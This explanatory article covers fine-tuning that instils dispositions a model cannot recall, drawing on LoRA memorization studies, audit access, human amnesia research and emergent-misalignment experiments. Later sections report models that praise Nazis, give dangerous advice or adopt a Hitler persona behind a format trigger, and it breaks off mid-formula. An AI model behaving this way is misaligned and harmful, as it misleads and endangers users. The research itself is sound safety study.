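# Training that changes a language model's behaviour without leaving content it can recall

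## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can leave the model with a lasting tendency that nothing in the dataset describes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on lists of three-digit numbers written by a model instructed to love owls. The fine-tuned model then named owls in 21.4% of its answers to questions such as which animal was its favourite, up from 1.3%.

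Someone who read that whole dataset would see only numbers, and the model could not quote a line about owls because the dataset contains none. This raises a practical question for anyone responsible for a model: if training can shape behaviour without leaving anything the model can repeat, what can the model report about the change, and what can an investigator learn from the data or the weights?

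### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position they compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and they adjust the weights so that this token becomes a little more likely. Fine-tuning usually repeats the procedure on far fewer examples, each pairing a prompt with the reply the developer wants. A single adjustment is a gradient step:

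θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights. L is the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the right token a high probability. The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps each step short, so subtracting η∇L moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current example.

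The step also changes what the model does with other inputs, since they all pass through the same weights. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an approximation for this side effect. If the model takes one small step on a training input u, the change in its log-probabilities for some other input o is roughly

Δ log p(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G is the gap between the model's prediction on the training input and the right answer. K multiplies the gradients of the two inputs, so it is large when the same weights drive both outputs. A rescales the result according to what the model already predicts for o. Ren illustrates the formula with a network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a "4" made the network more likely to answer "4" when shown a "9", and hardly affected its answer to a "0". In that experiment, K mostly agreed with human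 judgements of which digits look alike. But K depends on the network's gradients, so it need not match those judgements, and two inputs that look unrelated to a person could still have a large K.

After the step, the training example remains only as a slight change spread over many weights. Thousands of later steps then change those weights further. The finished model therefore contains no list of training examples to look up.

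Language models also have too little capacity to store all their pretraining data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by storing the strings. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They mention a current model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per weight, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. This is an extrapolation from much smaller models, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the model to be able to store all its training data.

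### LoRA, and how much a fine-tuned model can store

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Many experiments on open models use a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. For each weight matrix that the experimenter chooses to adapt, LoRA replaces the original with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a d × k matrix from the pretrained model. Training leaves it fixed and changes only two new matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. The number r is the rank of the update, which the experimenter sets far below d and k, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until training changes B.

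At a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, instead of about 16.8 million. But it also restricts the kind of change training can make, which can affect what a model learns. The owl preference, for example, was strongest at rank 64 and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning does not have pretraining's shortage of room, because its datasets are small. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 2 to 3.4 bits of storage per trainable number in LoRA adapters, counting both the B and A matrices. A rank-1 adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights stored 98% of the information in 1,600 random sequences of 64 tokens each. They also planted secret two-digit numbers in the training data for an ordinary task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the wanted answers, stored 92% of the bits in those secrets.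 GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model only on scores for its own answers, stored none of them, because the model rarely or never generated the secrets.

So information may remain in a model even when it can't be retrieved. A fine-tuned model may hold much of its training data in a form that it reproduces only under the right prompt, or never reproduces at all.

### Dispositions and recallable content

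A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as favouring owls or giving reckless advice. A single answer praising owls isn't evidence of a disposition, because the original model also gave one occasionally, so a disposition has to be measured by how often the behaviour occurs. To measure the preference for owls, Nief and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 50 differently worded prompts, collected 100 answers to each, and compared how often it favoured owls with how often the original model did.

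Recallable content is training material, or a fact about it, that the model can state when asked. This includes both a passage recited word for word and a correct description of what the fine-tuning data was about. A model can recall facts about its training data without revealing how the training changed its behaviour. For example, if asked about its fine-tuning, the number-trained model might correctly answer that it saw lists of numbers, but this gives no hint that it now favours owls.

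### Three claims that need separate evidence

When people say that a model "doesn't know" where its behaviour comes from, they may mean any of the following:

- The model cannot recall the training content.
- The model cannot report the disposition.
- An auditor cannot trace the disposition to the data.

Tracing a disposition means finding training examples whose removal or alteration would weaken or remove it if the model were retrained. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

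None of these claims implies another. In each of the invented cases below, exactly one of them holds.

| Invented case | Can the model recall the content? | Can it report the disposition? | Can an auditor trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer replies that all offer a refund. The model cannot reproduce or describe any of the replies, but says correctly that it leans towards refunds. When the developer edits out the offers and retrains, the leaning goes away. | No | Yes | Yes |
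| A model trains many times over on the same forty recipes, none with nuts. It recites them from their opening lines and leaves nuts out of new dishes too. Asked whether it avoids any ingredient, it says no. Retraining without the recipes brings the nuts back. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model recites several contracts from its training data and says correctly that its legal advice favours landlords. The developer retrains without the contracts, then without each other part of the data in turn, and tries combinations as well. The bias survives every time. | Yes | Yes | No |

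*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a real experiment close to the recipe case. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the model's score for stating the constraints explicitly fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Yet the model's verbal self-report was more accurate than a probe, a simple classifier used to predict the avoidance from the model's internal activity. The paper concludes that the model failed to list the constraints on request but had not lost access to them altogether. Whether a model "cannot report" something therefore always depends on how it is asked, and one failed question is weak evidence that it cannot.

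### Who the auditor is

Tracing depends just as much on who attempts it. The developer has the weights and the training data, an outside evaluator may have only the weights, and a customer has only a chat window.

The customer can establish that a tendency exists by asking enough questions. But the provider may have put hidden instructions (a system prompt) before every conversation, and their effect can look the same from the outside as the effect of training. The provider may also swap the model between two rounds of questions without telling anyone. An evaluator with the weights can run the model without hidden instructions, inspect its internal activity, and fine-tune it further to see what that reveals. Only the developer can try repeating the original training with some examples left out, because the evaluator doesn't have the examples.

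The usual terms blur this difference. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "white-box" for access to weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune. They class access to training data, code and documentation separately as "outside-the-box", and list checks on the data as possible only with that access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. A report of a "white-box audit" may therefore leave unclear whether the auditor could have looked for the source of a disposition.

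Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted the documents the assistant consults, or slipped instructions into its prompts. The firm can check its own logs, prompts and documents, and the model's provider can test whether the fine-tuning data caused this. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to probe the assistant from outside and build a stand-in model, and is much less confident in the conclusion.

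Most outside auditors are closer to the regulator's position than to the provider's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When such an auditor fails to trace a disposition, lack of access is enough to explain the failure. A developer who still fails after retraining the model, with access to all the data, has learned something about how the disposition arose.

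### Why absence of recall has to be tested

Language models recite some of their training text, sometimes at great length. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reproduced entire copyrighted books almost word for word when given a short opening passage. So we can't assume that a model has no recall of a particular dataset.

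The common test takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). Either result can easily be misread. A model may complete a passage because the text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter version of the test on Wikipedia text and found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token continuations it had never seen about 24% as often as ones from its training data.

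Their remedy is a comparison with matched text from outside the training data. The experimenter scores the suspected training passage by how probable the model makes it, scores N similar unseen passages in the same way, and computes

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 99 unseen passages, a training passage that outscores all of them gets p = 0.01. If the unseen passages score as well as the training passage, the test provides no evidence that the model memorized it. For the owl experiment, the test would compare number lists from the training set with lists that the same teacher generated but the experimenter held back.

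A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a model can memorize a passage without being able to produce it in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B and certain books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token continuation could count as memorized at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text was even less probable. No realistic number of attempts would produce such a passage. An experimenter who gets nothing back can conclude that the model did not reproduce the text under those prompts, but not that the weights hold no trace of it.

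## Memory experiments on people: learning without remembering

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for more than a century. People with amnesia sometimes change their behaviour because of an experience they cannot recall, and researchers have had to find ways to show that the recollection is missing rather than faint or badly tested. The usual terms come from *Implicit and Explicit Memory for New Associations in Normal and Amnesic Subjects* (Graf and Schacter, 1985) and a review, *Implicit Memory* (Schacter, 1987). Explicit memory is conscious recollection of a past event, and implicit memory is an effect of the event on later performance that does not require recollecting it.

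The patients in these experiments have trouble forming new lasting memories. Some have damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, or to the tissue around it. Others have Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking.

### Skills and words

The most famous case is weak evidence. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand and pricking an amnesic patient as they shook hands. The next day she refused to shake his hand, although she did not remember the prick. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* calls this an "anecdotal report". It covers one patient refusing one handshake, and nobody checked how often she refused handshakes from people who had never hurt her.

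Her explanation adds a further difficulty. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, reports that she told Claparède that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. She could state something true and relevant but couldn't say where she had learned it, which psychologists call source amnesia. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan produced it deliberately in 1984 by telling amnesic patients invented facts about people. The patients could later give some of the facts, but often said they had guessed or heard them elsewhere. Someone who asked these patients only about the learning session would have wrongly concluded that they had kept nothing they could state.

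Brenda Milner's work with the patient H.M. gives better evidence because she measured his learning over many trials. Surgeons had removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat epilepsy. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which is hard for anyone at first. He made ten attempts a day for three days. His errors fell steadily and he kept most of the improvement overnight, but each day he did not remember having done the task before.

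Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz found that learning can survive without recollection even for words, which are easy to report. This is less surprising for motor skills, which are hard to put into words even for people with good memories. In experiments published in 1968 and 1970, they showed amnesic patients words and tested them later. The patients did far worse than the comparison group when they had to recall the words or pick them out of a list, but about as well when they only had to identify the words from fragments.

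Psychologists call this effect priming. Schacter (1986) describes a common test for it, in which participants see the start of a word, such as CHA-, and complete it with the first word that comes to mind. People who have recently read CHAIR are more likely to write it, and the effect is about as large in amnesic patients as in other people. In 1984, Graf, Squire and Mandler gave participants the same word beginnings with two different instructions. The amnesic patients did as well as the other participants when told to write the first word that came to mind, but worse when told to use the letters as a clue for remembering the studied words.

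Priming can also occur without recognition in healthy people. Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982) had participants study 96 uncommon words, then tested them after an hour and again after a week. Over the week, participants became much worse at recognising the words, but their advantage in completing fragments of them barely changed. This advantage was about as large for words they failed to recognise as for words they recognised.

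Participants in these experiments already knew all the words, so reading one might only have made an old memory easier to reach. New associations are more relevant to fine-tuning, which can create new connections. Graf and Schacter tested them by having participants study pairs of unrelated words, then showing them the first three letters of one word beside either its original partner or a different word. Participants completed more of the studied words beside the original partner, but only if they had thought about how the two words were related when they studied them. Amnesic patients showed this effect too. But *Impaired priming of new associations in amnesia* (1989) repeated the design with pairs placed in sentences such as "A BELL was hanging over the baby's CRADLE" and found a deficit in amnesic patients. The evidence that amnesia spares priming is therefore much stronger for words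 people already know than for new links between words.

Amnesic patients might also see briefly flashed words less well, which could distort the comparison. Hamann and colleagues (1995) measured how much exposure patients needed to identify such words. They found that the patients needed a normal amount and showed normal priming, except that those with Korsakoff's syndrome did worse when the print was very small.

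### Preferences without the reasons for them

Learning to like or distrust someone is closer to the dispositions that fine-tuning can produce than completing CHA- with CHAIR is, because it can influence many later choices instead of the response to one word. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, tested this kind of learning in two experiments.

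In one experiment, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and control participants listened to unfamiliar melodies. Five minutes later they heard old and new melodies and said which they preferred. Having heard a melody before increased both groups' liking for it equally, though the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies were old.

In the other experiment, participants saw photographs of two men and heard a biography of each, which gave them a reason to prefer one. One man had done admirable things, such as saving a life, and the other had done terrible things, such as abusing his wife. About twenty days later the patients remembered almost nothing of the biographies, yet 78% preferred the good man. They rated the two men less extremely than the controls did. One plausible explanation is that the controls had both a feeling about each man and a memory of what he had done, whereas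 the patients had only the feeling.

People who remember almost nothing may still base a preference on the little they do remember. Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, argued that the only way to exclude this was to study someone with practically no memory for new facts. Their patient, Boswell, had lost the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides, along with connected regions, and could not learn new faces. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *Emotion-based learning*. Boswell spent time with people who had instructions to treat him well, neutrally or badly. A week later he saw photographs that paired one of these people with a stranger, and chose the person he would like best. He picked the kind person almost 80% of the time and the unkind one almost never. He could not recall any of the people he had met, even with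 hints.

This is strong evidence that a preference can outlast any memory of its cause, but it comes from one man with unusually extensive brain damage. It is less clear which parts of the brain such learning needs. Boswell had no working amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, so Tranel and Damasio concluded that this learning does not require it. Blessing, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Affective Learning and Psychophysiological Reactivity in Dementia Patients*, cite an experiment that suggests the opposite, in which a patient with hippocampal damage learned to associate faces with character traits about as well as controls did, but two patients with amygdala damage did not.

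Blessing and colleagues also ran the photograph experiment with a larger group of 16 people with dementia, most of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and 12 healthy people of similar age. Everyone rated three neutral faces, heard a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral biography for each, and rated the faces again after 190 minutes. The healthy participants recalled 8.5 details on average and the patients recalled none. When the patients had to pick the familiar face from each of three pairs, they got 1.63 right on average, compared with 1.5 expected from guessing. The patients' ratings still moved in the direction of the biographies.

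Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad films and happy films to five patients with hippocampal damage. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the patients took a memory test five to ten minutes after the films ended. Five healthy participants remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients, some of whom remembered nothing. Yet all five patients still felt the emotion about half an hour later, and their sadness lasted longer than that of the healthy participants. Feinstein suggested that the patients could not get over the sadness because they did not know what had caused it. The psychologist Merel Kindt pointed out that the experimenters did not test this explanation, which they could have done by telling the patients why they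 were sad.

This result is often presented alongside the others, but it is a poorer match for a disposition. The patients were still sad and may not have learned anything lasting. Boswell's choices a week later are a better match because they concerned particular people and reappeared when he saw their faces.

Some patients with amnesia can still learn preferences without recalling the experiences behind them, but many cannot. In *Implicit Memory for Music in Alzheimer's Disease*, patients with Alzheimer's disease neither recognised old melodies nor liked them more than new ones. Turnbull and colleagues describe mixed results on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and must learn which ones pay off over time. One patient with profound amnesia performed as well as controls over three weekly sessions, without recalling the earlier sessions or recognising the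 examiner. In another experiment, only 2 of 11 amnesic patients developed a preference for any of the decks, and in a third, none of five patients with hippocampal damage came to favour the good ones.

### Estimating two influences on the same answer

Healthy people can use both kinds of memory at once. If someone completes CHA- with CHAIR, they may remember reading it, or it may simply have come to mind. In 1991 Larry Jacoby published the process-dissociation procedure, a method for estimating how much each kind of memory contributes.

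Participants study a list of words and then complete word beginnings under two sets of instructions. For the inclusion test, they try to use a word from the list, and if they can't remember one they write whatever comes to mind. For the exclusion test, they must avoid words from the list. Let R be the probability that a participant recollects the studied word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Then the probabilities of writing a studied word are:

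inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R)

On the inclusion test, participants produce a studied word if they recollect it, or if it comes to mind without recollection. On the exclusion test, they produce a studied word only by mistake, when it comes to mind and they don't remember that it was on the list. The probability of recollecting a word is therefore R = inclusion − exclusion, and the probability that a word comes to mind when it isn't recollected is A = exclusion / (1 − R).

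Suppose participants write studied words 60% of the time on the inclusion test and 30% on the exclusion test. Then R = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and A = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. To find the effect of studying, the experimenter also needs a baseline, which is how often people write these words without having studied them. If the baseline is 33%, studying has raised the automatic tendency by about 10 percentage points. The exclusion score alone would not show this increase, because 30% is below the baseline.

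The equations assume that R and A are independent, meaning that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the participant recollects it. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman objected in 1995 that this is often false, because a word that is easy to recollect also tends to come to mind easily.

With the same numbers, the estimate of A depends heavily on the independence assumption. The exclusion score means that 30% of the time, the word came to mind automatically and the participant did not recollect it. A is that 30% plus the cases in which both happened, which neither test measures. If they never happened together, A would be 0.3. If every recollected word also came to mind automatically, A would be 0.6. If the two are independent, the overlap is R × A, or about 0.13, which gives the method's estimate of 0.43. The estimate of R is 0.3 in all three cases, so only the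 automatic part is in doubt, and researchers studying implicit memory most want to know that part.

### When a failure to report counts as evidence

Experimenters infer that someone learned without awareness from that person's failure to report what they learned. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that many such failures prove little, and proposed two criteria for judging them. The information criterion requires the test of awareness to cover the knowledge that drives the behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires it to be as sensitive to that knowledge as the behavioural test is.

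Research on artificial grammars shows why the information criterion matters. Participants memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then sort new strings by whether they follow the same rules. They do better than chance but usually cannot state the rules. Critics argued that people could sort many of the strings by knowing which pairs of letters had appeared together, and that participants could often report those pairs. The experimenters had asked about rules that the participants may never have used.

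A dispute over the Iowa Gambling Task concerned the same issue. The original researchers asked players two open questions, about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it, and concluded that some players chose well before they understood which decks were good. As Turnbull and colleagues recount, Maia and McClelland later used a detailed questionnaire and found knowledge that the open questions had missed. Most players who chose well could also report which decks were better. After 20 cards, players could say how good or bad the decks seemed, and after 50, most could identify the good ones.

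The dementia experiment has a similar weakness. Blessing and colleagues gave a point for recalling a detail such as "he stole a car" but none for a vague answer such as "he did something bad", even though that vague knowledge may be what made a patient dislike the face. The recognition test also asked each patient about only three pairs of faces, and the patients' scores varied so widely that their average is compatible with true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 69%. The experiment therefore shows that the patients remembered far less than the healthy participants did, but not that they remembered nothing.

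Sometimes a more sensitive test detects memory that a recall test misses. The amnesic gambler who kept pace with the controls had also studied pairs of words. He never recalled a pair in 40 attempts, but he did remarkably well when he only had to recognise them.

Evidence from amnesic patients counters some of this criticism of implicit learning. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, they learn artificial grammars about as well as other people, even though they have trouble remembering the strings they studied. Reber (2013) also objects to defining implicit learning by what people are aware of, and prefers to define it by the brain systems involved. If two memory systems learn from the same experience in parallel, a healthy person may be able to report what they learned even though that reportable knowledge did not guide their behaviour, so a successful report does not rule out implicit learning.

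Researchers still dispute whether there are separate memory systems. Roediger (1990) compared the two leading explanations of the time. The first was that different brain systems store different kinds of memory. The second was that the tests simply use different mental processes, because completing a word fragment depends on what the word looks like, while recalling the word depends more on its meaning.

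Shanks and his colleagues have defended a simpler account with a single memory system. In this account, each studied word leaves one memory trace, and both recognition and priming depend on the strength of that trace plus random noise. People will sometimes show priming for a word they fail to recognise just because the noise differs between the two tests. If priming is the noisier measure, a general weakening of memory can cause an obvious loss of recognition but a loss of priming too small to detect.

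Annette Kinder and Shanks tested a version of the single-system account with a small neural network in 2001. They imitated amnesia by lowering the network's learning rate, without removing any part of it. This reproduced the main pattern seen in patients, a clear deficit in recognition with little or none in priming and grammar learning. The hardest case for this account is E.P., a severely amnesic patient who showed normal priming although he recognised words no better than chance. If priming and recognition both depended on one weak memory trace, his priming should have suffered too. The evidence from such patients favours separate systems, but many milder dissociations in healthy people fit either account.

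### What carries over to language models

To show that fine-tuning gave a model a disposition without recallable content, an experimenter likewise needs a change in behaviour compared with a control, usually the original model, and a recall test that targets the right information and is sensitive enough to detect it. In the owl experiment, Nief and colleagues measured the preference with 5,000 answers, so a recall test of one question about the training data would plainly fail the sensitivity criterion. Asking the model to describe a pattern in its number lists could fail the information criterion, since the preference may not depend on any pattern that can be put into words. The same two criteria apply to tests in which models report on their own behaviour.

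The owl data has one advantage over most of the human experiments, because the number lists contained no facts about owls to remember. Ordinary people remember facts that could explain their preferences, so Tranel and Damasio needed a patient like Boswell.

Jacoby's equations are harder to apply to language models because they assume that a person who recollects a word can leave it out when told to. A model that keeps naming owls after an instruction to avoid them may just be bad at following instructions.

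Patients fail to recall the biographies because of brain damage, and the healthy controls' recall shows that the biographies were memorable. A fine-tuned model has no such damage, and there is no healthy version of it that went through the same training and can recall the data. When the model recites nothing, the experimenter therefore needs other evidence that the training could have left anything to recite.

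The experimenter also cannot assume a separate memory system, because fine-tuning changes one set of weights, or one LoRA adapter, and both the disposition and any recallable content must come from that. Kinder and Shanks's network shows that a dissociation between two tests need not mean there are two memory stores.

Finally, the model may have no episode to remember. Johnson, Kim and Risse's patients listened to a story about a man and later forgot it. The model's weights changed while software ran it on examples, which is not an event that it took part in and could later look back on. Saying that the model forgot its training suggests a recollection that may never have existed. The patients' liking for melodies is a closer parallel than their opinion of the two men, because they heard no reasons for liking the melodies and so had none to forget.

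AI researchers also use the term "implicit memory", but in ways that conflict with psychology and with each other. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for all the knowledge in a model's weights, including facts the model can readily state, which a psychologist would usually count as explicit. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for temporary information that a model builds up while processing text. This definition excludes the weights learned in pretraining, so a preference stored in them would not count as implicit memory.

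Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, borrow more from the psychology. Their 300 test items cover learned procedures, priming and conditioning. In a typical priming item, a model reads either an evocative passage, for example about an Arctic expedition, or a neutral one. After some unrelated technical text, it invents a name or slogan, and another model judges whether the result reflects the passage's theme. Of the 17 models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 65.3%, which they describe as far below their human participants. But each test takes place within a single conversation of around 500 tokens, with no fine-tuning. The Arctic passage is still in the model's context when it writes the slogan, so the model could probably quote it if asked, whereas Graf and Schacter's amnesic patients had no such text in front of them.

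## Fine-tuning on readable data that never states the resulting trait

Researchers have built several datasets in which a person can understand every example, but no example shows the trait the model acquires. The earliest experiments of this kind dealt with facts, and later ones with character.

### Facts that no example states

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then gave the model Pangolin's name and a question in English, and counted a reply in German as correct. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. After training on paraphrases instead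 of copies, it succeeded 17% of the time.

They called this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use information that is missing from the prompt. Even their smallest models learned to recall the descriptions but were much worse at acting on them. This is the reverse of the pattern in amnesia, since the models could easily recall the content but mostly did not show the behaviour.

The Pangolin data still contains the word "German". Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed even that kind of clue in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One example might give City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance only places it on a circle around Sydney, but distances from several cities together identify it as Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000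 km away, so that no example came close to giving the answer.

When asked which city the label stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. This is out-of-context generalization in the full sense, because the knowledge comes from training data that is absent from the prompt, and no single training example states it. In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could tell to some extent how biased a coin was, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them.

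GPT-3.5 probably learned the city's location during fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model recalled some of the distances when asked and worked out the city on the spot. When they put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, without letting it reason step by step, it did worse than after fine-tuning.

Both experiments used models that are now long outdated, and both found the ability unreliable. Later work has applied the same idea to traits. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 dataset with 90 personal questions whose answers all match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Many people could truthfully give any one of these answers. The 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format, and the dataset also includes 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the unusual format,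 the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers, and 11% of its answers to general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. It behaved normally when questions didn't use that format.

### A fact can be available to one question and not another

Although Treutlein and colleagues' results show that a model can sometimes state things that are not stated in its training data, a model can also fail to state a fact that is explicit in the data. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

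In a matching test with facts that put the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name from the description than a random name from the dataset. Yet models can easily reverse such a fact when it appears in the prompt.

The pattern is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

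Later work traced the failure partly to training these models to predict each word from the words before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which trains on a different objective. GLM answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, and Llama answered none correctly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that training on each text in both directions also helps.

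The reversal curse is a clear example of how a test can fail the information criterion of Shanks and St. John. An investigator who asked the model only who Uriah Hawthorne was would conclude that it had kept nothing, although it could name him almost every time when given his description.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant always writes code with security flaws. The user never asks for the flaws, and the assistant never mentions them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

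A security expert who read the dataset would notice that the code was bad. But the dataset contains nothing about politics or medicine, so the expert would find no example of the behaviour the model showed after training.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, which rules out the programming tasks themselves as the cause. The other kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that an educational request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write such code, and that without one, the code fits a malicious assistant better.

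Giving the training data an educational purpose removed the misalignment in ordinary conversation, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remained in conversations that resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and put the test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. Misalignment rose from almost nothing to 7.1%. One model gave a reasonable answer about gender roles under the ordinary prompt but answered "Women belong in the kitchen" under the classroom prompt. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either prompt, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

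How often a model gives misaligned answers after training on insecure code depends on the prompt. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised this to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from less than 2.1% to 43.3%.

Other datasets have produced very different misalignment rates. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on bad career advice and measured a rate of about 45%. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained a larger OLMo model on bad medical advice and measured 4.48%. The two teams used different test questions and different judge models, so these rates are weak evidence about which kind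 of advice causes more misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns about this problem and adds that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

Small changes to the training data can also affect how much misalignment appears. When Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that even the length of the responses could strongly affect the result. Many teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, but the topic of the training data alone doesn't reliably predict its rate.

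### Old bird names and a 19th-century persona

Bad code and bad advice look like warning signs, but in another 2025 experiment, Betley's team used data with nothing harmful in it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that each example asks the assistant to name a bird species. The answer is one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838, that are no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk".

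After fine-tuning on these old bird names, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds. The examples give no dates and express no views about the world. An ornithologist might well recognise the names as old, but someone can use an old name for a hawk without otherwise talking or thinking like a person from the 19th century.

The effect is much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models on the old bird names alone, and the models showed the persona in at most 10% of their answers to general questions. Adding modern bird names to the data made the persona far more common.

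### The persona account

Both results have the same popular explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, including helpful experts, criminals and Victorian naturalists. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss by making the model write more like whichever kind would have written the training examples. This also changes its answers on other subjects, because it imitates the same kind of writer there.

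A simplified formula shows how this could work. Suppose the model's probability for a reply is a weighted average over characters c:

p(reply | prompt) = Σ w(c) · p(reply | prompt, c)

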